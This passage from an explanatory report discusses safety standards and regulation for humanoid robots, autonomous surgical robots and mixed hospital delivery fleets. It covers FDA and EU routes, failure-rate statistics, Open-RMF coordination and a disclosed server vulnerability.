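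Robot Today calls this the first complete national system of its kind, but much of it has yet to be written. In August the ministry issued a draft guideline proposing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The guideline also calls for standard methods of grading capabilities and a unique identifier for each robot. China is therefore ahead in planning, but not necessarily in having a fall test that a manufacturer could pass today. A government programme aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, before the 2028 target for the standards.

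A Chinese intelligence grade would apply to the robot and stay with it from one workplace to another. ISO 10218 and its American version assess safety for each application, so the same robot needs a new assessment when its task or surroundings change. The difference is smaller for ISO 25785-1, which also covers the robot itself. A high intelligence grade would not show that a robot can crouch safely after a motor fails, nor would passing every stopping test show that it can do its job well.

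One robot could probably satisfy both the ISO and the Chinese requirements. Its maker could design one controlled stop, test it once and use the results in both sets of documents, while obtaining a capability grade for China. The grade would count for little in the ISO assessment, and an integrator in Ohio would still have to assess its own site. The requirements could conflict if China prescribed interfaces or data practices that other countries did not accept. ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists an ISO working draft from April 2026 on datasets for humanoids, which partly overlaps with the Chinese rules on data. If the two texts agreed, a manufacturer would not have to document its training data twice.

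### Wait for the standard, or assess each site?

Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before they work around the public or untrained people. Buyers cannot easily judge a balancing robot's safety, and demonstrations don't help much. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) notes that a polished video shows a robot under ideal conditions, not in the rare and confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. He expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026, shortly before ISO 25785-1 is due. Mike Oitzman, a robotics journalist, sees an advantage in the delay because developers have less reason to rush and more time to collect the training data their robots lack.

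The argument for deploying now is that deployment provides needed experience. By putting robots to work, Agility Robotics learned that an external controller could make Digit fall, and it now contributes to the standard. Site assessments are also already available. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed an inspection by an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory at an online retailer's warehouse. Such inspections check for mechanical dangers, electric shock and hazards from interaction with people. The company acknowledges that the result applies only to that site.

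That is good enough for a robot behind a barrier, because an inspector can check the barrier. There is much less evidence that a robot is safe without one. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, but behind barriers, so those hours are of little use for estimating how often the robots would hurt someone without them.

Suppose people come close to an unfenced humanoid ten times an hour and it crouches each time. If every fall during a crouch counted as a dangerous failure, performance level d would allow fewer than one fall in 10 million crouches. By the 3/n rule, showing this by trial alone would take 30 million crouches without a fall. A hundred robots crouching once a minute, day and night, would need about seven months to complete that many.

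No inspector can do that during a site visit, but a manufacturer with a large fleet could nearly do it. The manufacturer could also combine the trials with an analysis of what happens when each part fails. A factory that wants an unfenced humanoid before 2028 should ask for those results first. Until it has them, it can use floor scanners to stop the robot and make it kneel while people are still outside the area where it could fall on them.

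## Surgical robots that carry out steps themselves

Surgeons still steer most surgical robots in hospitals by hand, but in animal experiments robots have begun to clip, cut and burn tissue on their own. A humanoid robot in a factory can kneel before anyone comes close enough to be hurt. A surgical robot cannot rely on distance to keep the patient safe, because it works inside the patient's body, sometimes while holding a blood vessel closed.

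### Six levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale for medical robots much like the one for cars:

| Level | Division of work | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps scaling down hand movements | An arm that a surgeon steers from a console |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the tool | A drill that resists leaving a marked area |
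| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, and the robot performs it while the surgeon monitors | Stitching along a line the surgeon has marked |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot works out a strategy, and a person chooses or approves it | Milling bone to a plan the surgeon has accepted |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
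| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs entire operations |

The autonomy levels describe how work is divided between the surgeon and the robot, which is only loosely related to danger. A level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do less harm than a level 0 robot that a surgeon uses to repair a heart.

Experts also disagree about which autonomy level particular machines have. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating rooms, puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine removes tissue by itself. But under Yang and colleagues' definition, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions. A lower level fits these machines better, since a laser that carries out the surgeon's settings isn't making medical decisions.

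### What the American regulator has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency cleared from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at 1, so their level 1 includes the surgeon-steered robots that Yang and colleagues put at level 0.

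One of the three level 3 robots, TSolution One, plans a knee or hip operation for the individual patient and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Another positions needles for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles. Bone suits this kind of robot because it is rigid, whereas soft tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it. A scan of bone taken before the operation therefore still matches the patient on the table.

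Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data with their clearance. All three level 3 robots did, as did three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Two robots had machine learning features according to their FDA submissions. Three more had them according to their makers' websites, but their FDA summaries did not mention any.

Newer surgical robots mostly keep the surgeon in control. The FDA authorised the Hugo robot in December 2025, and Cleveland Clinic (2026) describes a surgeon operating it from an open console. MassRobotics' *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot* describes a table-mounted arm that is also under the surgeon's direct control. Moon Surgical's Maestro has more autonomy because its machine-learning software moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in view. A mistake in that task normally spoils the surgeon's view and does not cut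 anything. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* reports that some dental robots drill the jaw or place an implant according to a plan, under continuous supervision.

### Seventeen steps on eight pig gallbladders

In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University and its partners had a robot perform part of a gallbladder removal without anyone steering it. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on eight gallbladders taken from pigs, using a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally operate by hand. The robot closed the duct and the artery with clips, then cut between the clips. It did not perform the whole removal, despite the ZME Science headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

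The software consists of two models. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the upper model, a planner, examines the five latest images from the endoscope (the surgical camera) every three seconds. It then produces the next task in words (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no flag for whether something has gone wrong, and a corrective instruction (such as moving the right arm to the right).

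The lower model receives the task if the flag is off and the correction if it is on. The model combines those words with images from the endoscope and cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Both models learned from roughly 17 hours of recordings in which people operated the robot on 34 other gallbladders. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the team also recorded operators deliberately putting the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then recovering. In the tests, the clip applier once reached for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. ZME Science reports about six such corrections per procedure.

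The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders. The planner chose the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but picked the right correction only 70% of the time. A poor correction often delays the robot by only a few seconds, because the planner checks again and can issue another. People still loaded clips and swapped tools while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

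Corrections matter because small risks add up over a long procedure. Suppose each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently, with no second attempt. The robot would then complete all 17 steps in about 60% of procedures (0.97¹⁷). Allowing one retry per step, with the same odds, would raise this to about 98%. But retries only help with mistakes the robot can undo, such as missing with a clip applier, and not with mistakes like cutting the wrong duct.

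### How much eight successes prove

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a high failure rate. If the robot failed in a proportion p of procedures, it would succeed eight times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁸. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 31%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 37.5%, but it is accurate only for larger numbers of trials.) To bring the bound down to 1%, the team would need about 300 procedures without a failure. A 1% bound would still be a modest standard, because Americans undergo this operation about 700,000 times a year and a 1% failure rate would affect about 7,000 patients.

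The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A gallbladder on a bench does not bleed when the robot cuts its artery, move as the patient breathes, or lie among other organs that block the view. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the software still performed well although it had never trained on that appearance. However, dye does not keep pumping out of a cut artery and hide the place where the clip should go. Tests on dead tissue also cannot show whether a clip leaks a day later or whether the patient recovers.

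### Moving to live animals

Quast's *No Hands on Deck* cites reports that the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MedBot, removed the gallbladder of a live pig in December 2025. The robot reportedly completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after adjusting itself, with minimal correction. A result from one pig shows that the operation is possible, but provides almost no information about how often it would fail.

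In a Korean experiment from September 2026, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits. They trained software on these recordings and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. In three, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut through it with a high-frequency electric current, without the surgeon touching the arms' controls. The robot's part took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped an arm before the robot had begun, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

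The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation to perform, so the system was closer to level 2 than to full autonomy. The team had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but on endoscope images from the live animals it matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In the team's simulator, the robot safely reached and gripped the tissue in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when given a phase predicted by software trained on the demonstration videos.

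With one failure in four, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 75%. Even if the fourth rabbit is excluded because the learned software never got to act, the bound is 63%. The experiment is more useful for showing that a regulator who saw only prediction errors would have preferred a more dangerous version of the software. As the team let more layers of the software's vision model adapt during training, the average error in predicting what the surgeon had done fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. There were only 16 runs of each version, but the difference is large.

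Training first on rabbit cadavers also helped little. It reduced the prediction error when live recordings were scarce, but made almost no difference when the team used all of them, and it never changed which versions passed the team's acceptance tests.

### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). It has so far treated surgical robots as Class II, following a precedent from 1993, when it cleared a robot that held a surgeon's camera. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, 44 took this route.

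The other five used the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The FDA assesses the new device's risk and sets controls for its type, and later devices can then use it as a predicate. For example, CMR Surgical's Versius robot received De Novo authorisation in October 2024. Its successor, Versius Plus, later received 510(k) clearance for gallbladder operations, according to Medical Design & Development's *CMR Surgical's Robot Earns FDA Clearance*.

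Comparing a robot with a predicate saves companies from proving again what earlier devices have established, but small differences can add up. One robot might follow the surgeon's hand, the next might also steer the camera, and a third might hold tissue aside without instructions. Each could look much like the one before it, even though the third does something the first did not. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and suggest using levels of autonomy to decide when two robots are no longer equivalent.

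Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey that put the average cost at $94 million, compared with $31 million for a 510(k) device. They thought some future robots might need premarket approval. The higher cost could keep small companies out, but it would pay for evidence that comparison with a predicate device cannot provide, such as how often a new robot's software will mistake one duct for another.

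### Agreeing on software changes in advance

Every software update raises the question of whether the original clearance still holds. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker introduce specified changes without applying again. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, describes the plan's three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol with tests that each one must pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

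The maker of a robot that moves the surgical camera might plan to retrain its software on more operations. The protocol could require the new version to lose sight of the instrument no more often than the old one on a fixed set of recordings. If the new version passed, the maker could release it. Making the robot hold tissue as well would add a function outside the plan and need another submission.

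The value of a plan depends on its tests. A plan that accepted any version with a lower prediction error would have let through the versions of Yee and colleagues' software that strained against the entry port. Tests in which the software controls an arm, in simulation or on tissue, would have caught them. Plans also work better for updates that the maker tests before release than for a robot that keeps learning in each hospital. epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026) summarises an analysis from King's College London, which warns that regulators authorise a device as it is at approval, while a system that keeps learning poses a different kind of risk.

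### The European route

According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, surgical robots in the EU usually fall into class IIb or III of the Medical Device Regulation, the two highest of its four classes. A notified body must therefore examine them before sale. The manufacturer has to show that the robot meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements, so similarity to an earlier robot is not enough by itself. Data from an equivalent device can still form part of the clinical evidence.

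For the engineering, manufacturers can use IEC 80601-2-77, the international standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. The Johner Institute explains that the standard requires manufacturers to analyse the risks of each direction the robot can move in, limit force and speed, define an emergency stop and a controlled stop, and protect against unintended movement. The surgeon's controls must also stay aligned with the instruments, so that moving a hand left always moves the instrument left.

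These limits, like a factory arm's safety controller, do not catch a movement that stays within them but does the wrong thing. A robot could follow its plan exactly, moving slowly and gently, and still cut the wrong duct. Yee and colleagues' robot had to meet five conditions before it could switch on the cutting current, including two requests in a row, a closed jaw and a switch under the operator's control. None of the five concerned which tissue was in the jaw, so the surgeon had to check that.

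### What the FDA said in 2026

In 2015 the FDA began to favour the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that a surgeon directly and continuously controlled every robot it had cleared. By August 2026 an FDA official was listing robots with "autonomous assistance features" as examples of autonomous devices. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a talk to military medical researchers, Agler (2026) described benefits such as consistency, less fatigue and care in remote places. Agler also warned that a machine may act on a mistake before anyone can interrupt it, that clinicians may defer to it when it is wrong, and that they may lose track of the patient's condition when they have less to do.

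For robot makers, the most important statement in Agler's slides was that once a maker adds autonomy, "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (premarket approval). This was a talk, not formal guidance, and it did not specify how much autonomy would trigger that requirement.

Later that month the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It isn't specifically about surgical robots, but some of its ideas would apply to them. The agency might rate each device by its degree of autonomy and the harm its errors could cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. It might then test the device somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency doubts developers can test a representative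 sample of such a device's possible inputs and outputs.

In the paper, the FDA also asks whether devices that take several steps by themselves, with fewer chances for human review, need extra oversight. In surgery they probably do, because a person can check a written diagnosis before acting on it but may have less than a second to stop a cut. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how the two scales relate to Classes I to III. A maker therefore cannot tell from the paper when autonomy would move its robot into Class III.

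Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes another proposal, under which the developer of a general AI model could give the FDA confidential information about it, and device makers could then refer to that information in their own applications. This would help a robot maker whose supplier refuses to share the information directly. But the robot maker would still have to test the model with its own arms and cameras, since the model's developer cannot know how quickly those arms stop.

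### Would an autonomous robot be practising medicine?

The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. Yang and colleagues argue that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be both a device and a practitioner. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons.

The argument is strongest for decisions that now require a doctor's judgement, such as whether to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. An engineering test can show that the robot cuts in the planned place, but judging whether it should have cut at all takes medical expertise. However, some devices already treat patients without a doctor approving each treatment. Agler's examples include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and implants that correct an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which the FDA regulates as devices.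 A doctor prescribes them for a defined purpose, and a robot that only clips and cuts under a surgeon's supervision could fit the same pattern.

Suspending a robot's licence would also stop every copy of it, whereas a medical board can suspend one careless surgeon without affecting the others. Only the robot's maker would be penalised, while doctors risk their own careers. The profession's knowledge may be more useful in setting the tests, which is close to what the FDA's discussion paper proposes, with the agency keeping the power to withdraw the device. One authority would then be responsible for a robot whose engineering and judgement are hard to separate.

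### When something fails inside the patient

If the software crashes while the robot's instruments are inside a patient, holding still is often the best first response. Brakes can lock the arms, and the robot can switch off any cutting current immediately. But the patient's breathing moves the tissue, so a locked instrument that is gripping it can pull or tear it. If an artery is bleeding, the stopped robot may also block the surgeon from reaching it.

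Withdrawing the instruments after a fault gets them out of the way, and an empty one can usually slide back along the path it entered by. A closed gripper has to open first, which could release a vessel it was holding shut. Pulling out a needle halfway through a stitch may do more damage than leaving it in place. Withdrawal also requires working motors and accurate information about the instrument's position, and the fault may have affected either. The right response therefore depends on what each instrument is holding, and a single stop button cannot adjust for that.

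In a safer design, the robot would hold its position, switch off the current, show the surgeon what each instrument is gripping and wait for a decision, but this works only if the surgeon is ready. In Yee and colleagues' experiment, the controller limited the instruments to 50 mm per second. At that speed, an instrument travels 25 mm in the half second a surgeon might need to notice an error and react, which is far enough to damage a neighbouring organ. Automatic limits therefore have to handle fast errors, leaving slower ones to the surgeon.

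The handover with the fourth rabbit was an easy case. One arm had started close to its joint limits, and the automatic check stopped it before the robot touched any tissue. A fault halfway through the cut would have been a much harder test.

Handing control to the surgeon may become more difficult as robots improve. Yang and colleagues warn that surgeons' manual skills may decline as machines do more of the work, yet the surgeon would have to take over in the cases the robot could not manage. Regular practice would help. Asking the surgeon to confirm each cut would also help, since it takes seconds and allows the surgeon to stop a wrong cut before it does damage. However, a surgeon who has approved a hundred correct cuts may not look closely at the next.

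The Johner Institute raises the possibility that a robot might one day control sudden bleeding faster than a person, so that waiting for approval would endanger the patient. That would justify letting the robot act alone in such an emergency, but only after trials had shown that it controlled bleeding better than a person. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, recommends specifying a handover plan, failure modes, override rights and an accountable supervisor for each automated function. Hospitals could ask for this now, before robots reach the higher levels of autonomy.

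### A surgeon in Florida and a patient in Angola

In June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola by controlling MedBot's Toumai robot from across the Atlantic. Operations like this belong at level 0 because they are remote-controlled, not autonomous. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) describes two operations on pigs in 2026. Despite the headline, these also belong at level 0, because surgeons steered the robots from elsewhere.

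Distance adds a delay that no equipment can remove. Orlando is about 11,000 km from Luanda, Angola, and light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 km per second. Sending a command and receiving the picture of its effect therefore takes at least 0.11 seconds, not counting cable detours or video processing. In a 2001 operation between New York and Strasbourg, the delay averaged about 0.155 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels 10 mm before the surgeon sees it move. Surgeons can compensate by working more slowly, but they cannot respond to sudden bleeding as quickly as someone in the room.

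A lost connection is more dangerous than a steady delay. The robot has to detect the loss itself and stop, and a surgeon beside the patient must be able to finish the operation by hand. Patel had a surgical team with the patient in Angola for this reason. A second data line on a separate cable also helps. The need for a local surgeon limits how far remote surgery can help places that have none.

Authorities generally treat an operation as taking place where the patient is, so a surgeon abroad usually needs permission to practise there. The robot also needs permission, and its regulatory status may differ between the surgeon's country and the patient's. Quast notes that the FDA had authorised the Toumai robot only for clinical trials and research in the United States.

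No general international rule determines which hospital is responsible if the patient is harmed. The patient's hospital would normally be responsible for its own staff, the patient's consent and the emergency plan, while the surgeon's hospital might be responsible for the surgeon's work. If the connection failed and the local team took over too late, each hospital could blame the other or the telecoms company. A careful agreement, made before the operation, would specify who decides to disconnect the remote surgeon, how long the team waits for the connection to return and which insurer pays first. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) meeting in July listed safety and liability in cross-border surgery, and the need for a common telecoms framework, as topics for regulators.

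Better automation could make a lost connection less dangerous. If the connection failed while the surgeon was closing a clip on an artery, the robot might do less harm by finishing the movement than by stopping halfway. It would then be acting autonomously for a second or two, and its maker would have to show that it could determine when finishing was safer.

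## Hospital delivery robots from different makers

A robot that carries medicines or linen through a hospital can usually stop without hurting anyone, unlike a surgical robot clipping an artery, but it may then block a corridor that beds, staff and other robots need. Hospitals often buy these robots for one task at a time, from makers whose control systems do not exchange messages. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) describes the result at Singapore's Changi General Hospital in 2018, when robots from different manufacturers brought one another to a standstill in shared hallways.

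### Two safe robots in one corridor

Suppose two robots, each 0.7 m wide, meet in a corridor 2.4 m wide. Each has passed its maker's safety tests and keeps 0.4 m clear on both sides. They would need 2.6 m to pass each other (two robots and three gaps), so each stops and waits for the other to move. If they stop partly alongside each other, they leave a gap of 1 m, which is too narrow for most hospital beds.

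These robots block each other because they have no common system, even though neither is faulty. The robotaxis in Wuhan, by contrast, probably stopped together because of something they shared. Hospital staff who press an emergency stop may also expect every robot nearby to halt, when the button works on only one maker's fleet. The white paper cites advice from Singapore's workplace safety council to display at each button whether it stops a zone, a subsystem or everything.

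Changi's robotics centre and the software organisation Open Robotics began work on a common system in 2018, according to Robohub's *RoMi-H bringing robot traffic control to healthcare*. Singapore's hospitals call their version RoMi-H, which is built on the open-source software Open-RMF. Changi General Hospital and Changi Airport both use Open-RMF, according to The Robot Report.

### How Open-RMF reserves routes, doors and lifts

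Each maker keeps its own fleet manager, the software that directs its robots. An adapter connects each fleet manager to Open-RMF. Open Robotics' *RMF Core Overview* explains that every fleet reports its robots' planned routes, and Open-RMF puts them in one schedule.

The software then looks ahead for conflicts. It gives each robot a footprint, roughly the space it occupies, and a larger area that other robots should keep out of. If one robot's footprint is due to enter another's area, each fleet manager proposes new routes, and a program installed by the integrator chooses among them. Open Robotics' *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the standard program picks the proposal with the smallest total delay and gives no robot priority. A hospital will probably want a different rule. Changi's planning software, for example, can put an urgent medicine delivery ahead of a drinks order.

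How well this works depends on how much control each maker allows:

| Maker's system | What Open-RMF can do |
|---|---|
| Full control | Follow each robot, change its route and pause it |
| Traffic light | Follow each robot, pause it and let it continue |
| Read only | Follow each robot, so that other fleets can avoid it |
| No interface | Nothing |

A shared space can have only one read-only fleet, meaning one whose robots can be tracked but not controlled, because robots from two such fleets could meet head-on and neither could be made to give way. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* requires makers to provide at least a way to pause and resume each robot.

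The hospital's document also sets out how a robot takes a shared lift. The robot stops in the lobby and reports its position. The middleware switches the lift from passenger to robot mode and calls it. The robot enters only after the middleware has confirmation that the lift has arrived with its doors open. Once the robot reports that it is inside, the middleware sends the lift to the right floor. The robot gets out, and the lift then returns to passenger use. Another robot's request cannot simply interrupt the trip, because an adapter screens all requests before they reach the lift (Open Robotics' *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)*). Doors work similarly, except that the robot waits on the far side until the door has closed. In Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare*, a robot called Temi-Bot pauses near a lift lobby to let Missy-Bot, from another maker, come out.

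The schedule prevents traffic jams but cannot reliably prevent collisions. Changi normally requires robots to report their position once a second. Two robots moving toward each other, each at 1 m/s, get 2 m closer between reports. Open Robotics therefore relies on each robot's own sensors to avoid nearby obstacles.

### A fire alarm at the lift

Robot A, carrying medicines, is waiting for a lift. Robot B, from a different maker, is coming towards it with linen when the fire alarm sounds.

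In a public library in Tampines, where a Singapore government team tried out Open-RMF, the fire alarm is connected directly to the lift, so the lift responds without waiting for the software. RMF@TRL's *Lift and Doors Integration* explains that when the alarm goes off, the lift immediately leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and holds its doors open. Its controller ignores further robot requests until someone restarts it, so robot A can no longer use the lift.

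Open-RMF then instructs both fleets to clear the way. Changi requires robots to be able to move to predetermined areas, and each maker's system has to drive its own robot there. The lift's controller controls the lift, Open-RMF sets the robots' destinations, and each robot checks for itself whether the next metre is clear.

Both robots might head for the same parking spot. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* lists parking spots among the things robots compete for and describes a reservation system to assign them. Without reservations, the robot that arrives second could be left waiting in the corridor it was supposed to clear. Changi requires a robot already inside the lift to get out and park elsewhere, but a lift like the library's would take it to the first floor, so the robot needs a map of that floor and a parking area there too.

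If robot A has lost its network connection, it will not receive the instruction. Under Changi's rules, the sender repeats a message until the receiver confirms it or a time limit passes. If the time limit passes, the system alerts the integrator, but robot A will probably stay in front of the lifts unless its maker has programmed it to do something else. Robot B is already moving, and its response also depends on its maker. It might stop at once, possibly in a doorway where it would keep a fire door from closing, or it might finish the part of its route that it already had permission to drive.

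The integrator can reduce this risk by giving robots permission to drive only as far as places where they can stand without blocking anyone. Both makers could then program their robots to continue to the next such place if the connection fails, but a robot that has broken down can't do this. In the discussion *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*, alex-roba suggested pausing all nearby robots until someone removes the broken one. That would help on an ordinary day, but during a fire it would leave more obstacles in the corridor.

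### Who has tested the combination

The library team tested parts of this situation. In simulation, robots from two makers shared a lift and a door without trouble, according to RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022). When the simulated alarm sounded, a robot travelling along its usual lanes went to a safe spot, but a robot halfway through scanning bookshelves did not go there until someone cancelled its task by hand. ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* records a later correction to how the emergency manoeuvre interacted with finishing a task, which may have fixed a related fault.

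The team's final tests at the library included five runs with a fire alarm. Even if all five succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 45%. The handbook describes no test that combined two makers' robots, a fire alarm and a lost connection.

*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* describes a 2022 field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where a mixed fleet of robots carried samples from intensive care to the laboratory through narrow, crowded hallways. The test built on the same software, which the researchers said was not yet fully mature.

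Changi requires automated software tests twice a day, a simulation whenever a new device joins the system, and acceptance tests before deployment. Makers must work with the integrator to ensure that their robots respond to fire alarms, but Changi's list of minimum tests does not mention them.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three makers form three pairs. If each robot in a pair can be driving, waiting, charging, in a lift or in a doorway, and either online or offline, there are 3 × 25 × 4 = 300 situations. A simulator could run all of them overnight. The hospital could then check a few during its fire drills, when real doors close and people fill the corridors.

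### Why a shared message format is not a safety function

Factories and warehouses often use VDA 5050 instead, a standard from Germany's car and machinery industries that defines the messages between robots from any maker and one central fleet control. Open-RMF coordinates the makers' own fleet managers, whereas a VDA 5050 fleet control can send orders directly to each robot. An order lists the points the robot should pass, and the robot may drive only as far as the last point that fleet control has released.

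VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), version 3.0 of the standard, lets a site mark zones that a robot must ask permission to enter. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released point. This suits a factory where that point is a marked waiting place, but could be dangerous in a hospital if the point is next to a fire exit.

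The standard explicitly excludes safety requirements, methods for resolving traffic conflicts, the division of responsibilities and cybersecurity. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the university institute at KIT that leads its development, adds that the robots must still comply with local safety standards.

A common format ensures that every robot interprets "stop" the same way, but not that the message arrives, that the brakes work or that stopping is the right response. VDA 5050 sends orders on a "best effort" basis, so the network may lose some. If it lost one message in a million and each robot were sent one a second, each robot would miss one about every 12 days. Performance level d, by comparison, allows less than one dangerous failure in 114 years. Most lost messages would do no harm, but a person's safety should not depend on a single message arriving.

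Engineers can build a safety function on an unreliable network if the robot stops whenever expected messages do not arrive. The permission zones use the same principle. But the maker still has to show that the robot detects the missing messages and brakes in time, and the hospital has to make sure it does not stop somewhere dangerous.

Singapore has two relevant standards. Singapore Standards Council's *TR 130:2025* (2025) covers how to integrate several fleets but, like VDA 5050, leaves out the logic for resolving traffic conflicts. Singapore Standards Council's *SS 713:2025* (2025) goes further on safety by specifying the information robots, lifts and doors must exchange, including during fire evacuations and power cuts.

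### Five flaws in one control server

In April 2022, the security company Cynerio (2022) disclosed five flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, a notice from the US cyber security agency, confirmed that an attacker could take full control of the robots' functions, disable the system or obtain sensitive information. It rated the most serious flaw 9.8 out of 10.

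Cynerio said attackers could delay medicines and laboratory samples, make robots obstruct lifts or crash into people, and record patients through the robots' cameras. Cynerio sells security to hospitals, so it has an interest in alarming them, but the official finding that attackers could take full control of the robots makes most of these outcomes plausible. CISA knew of no public exploits targeting the flaws.

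Aethon fixed them in version 24 of the server software and checked that firewalls were active at every site. Some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware or an updated operating system. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), a US health department alert, repeated CISA's advice that hospitals keep such systems off the public internet and separate from their business networks.

A server like this is a common point of failure for one maker's fleet. Middleware such as Open-RMF extends this risk to every connected fleet, along with the lifts and doors. The library team did not make cyber security a primary concern because they reasoned that an interruption to shelf scanning and cleaning would hardly affect the public. That was sensible for a library but would not suit a hospital that relies on robots to deliver medicines.

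The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most connected products, including delivery robots. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Had these rules applied at the time, Aethon would have had to report its flaws only if attackers had used them, but the 2027 duties would have required it to fix them either way.

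From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require that connecting a machine to another device does not create a hazard, and that the machine's control system can withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. These duties fall mainly on each product's maker, so a hospital can have secure robots, a secure lift and an adapter between them that nobody maintains. Volunteers who publish free software have few duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a hospital should make sure the company selling it an Open-RMF system accepts responsibility for updating the whole package.

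### The gaps in Singapore's white paper

The white paper grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where more than 140 industry representatives discussed what was holding back robots and other machines that use AI. It lists five gaps in standards: data governance and privacy, AI safety and reliability, workplace safety, interoperability, and the certification of quality and performance.

The interoperability gap often begins when a hospital buys a robot, because buyers rarely require it to work with other makers' systems and have no agreed test to check a seller's claim that it does. Singapore has started to address this with ELEVATE, a test site where makers can try their robots with lifts and building systems through Open-RMF. A robot that passes there should be easier to install, though its maker will not have tested it with every other robot in a particular hospital.

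The paper criticises treating functional safety and cyber security separately, since an attack on software can cause a physical injury. It also says safety assurance usually ends when a robot enters service, leaving later updates unexamined. This matters more in a mixed fleet, where one maker's update can disrupt an arrangement that the other makers tested with the old version.

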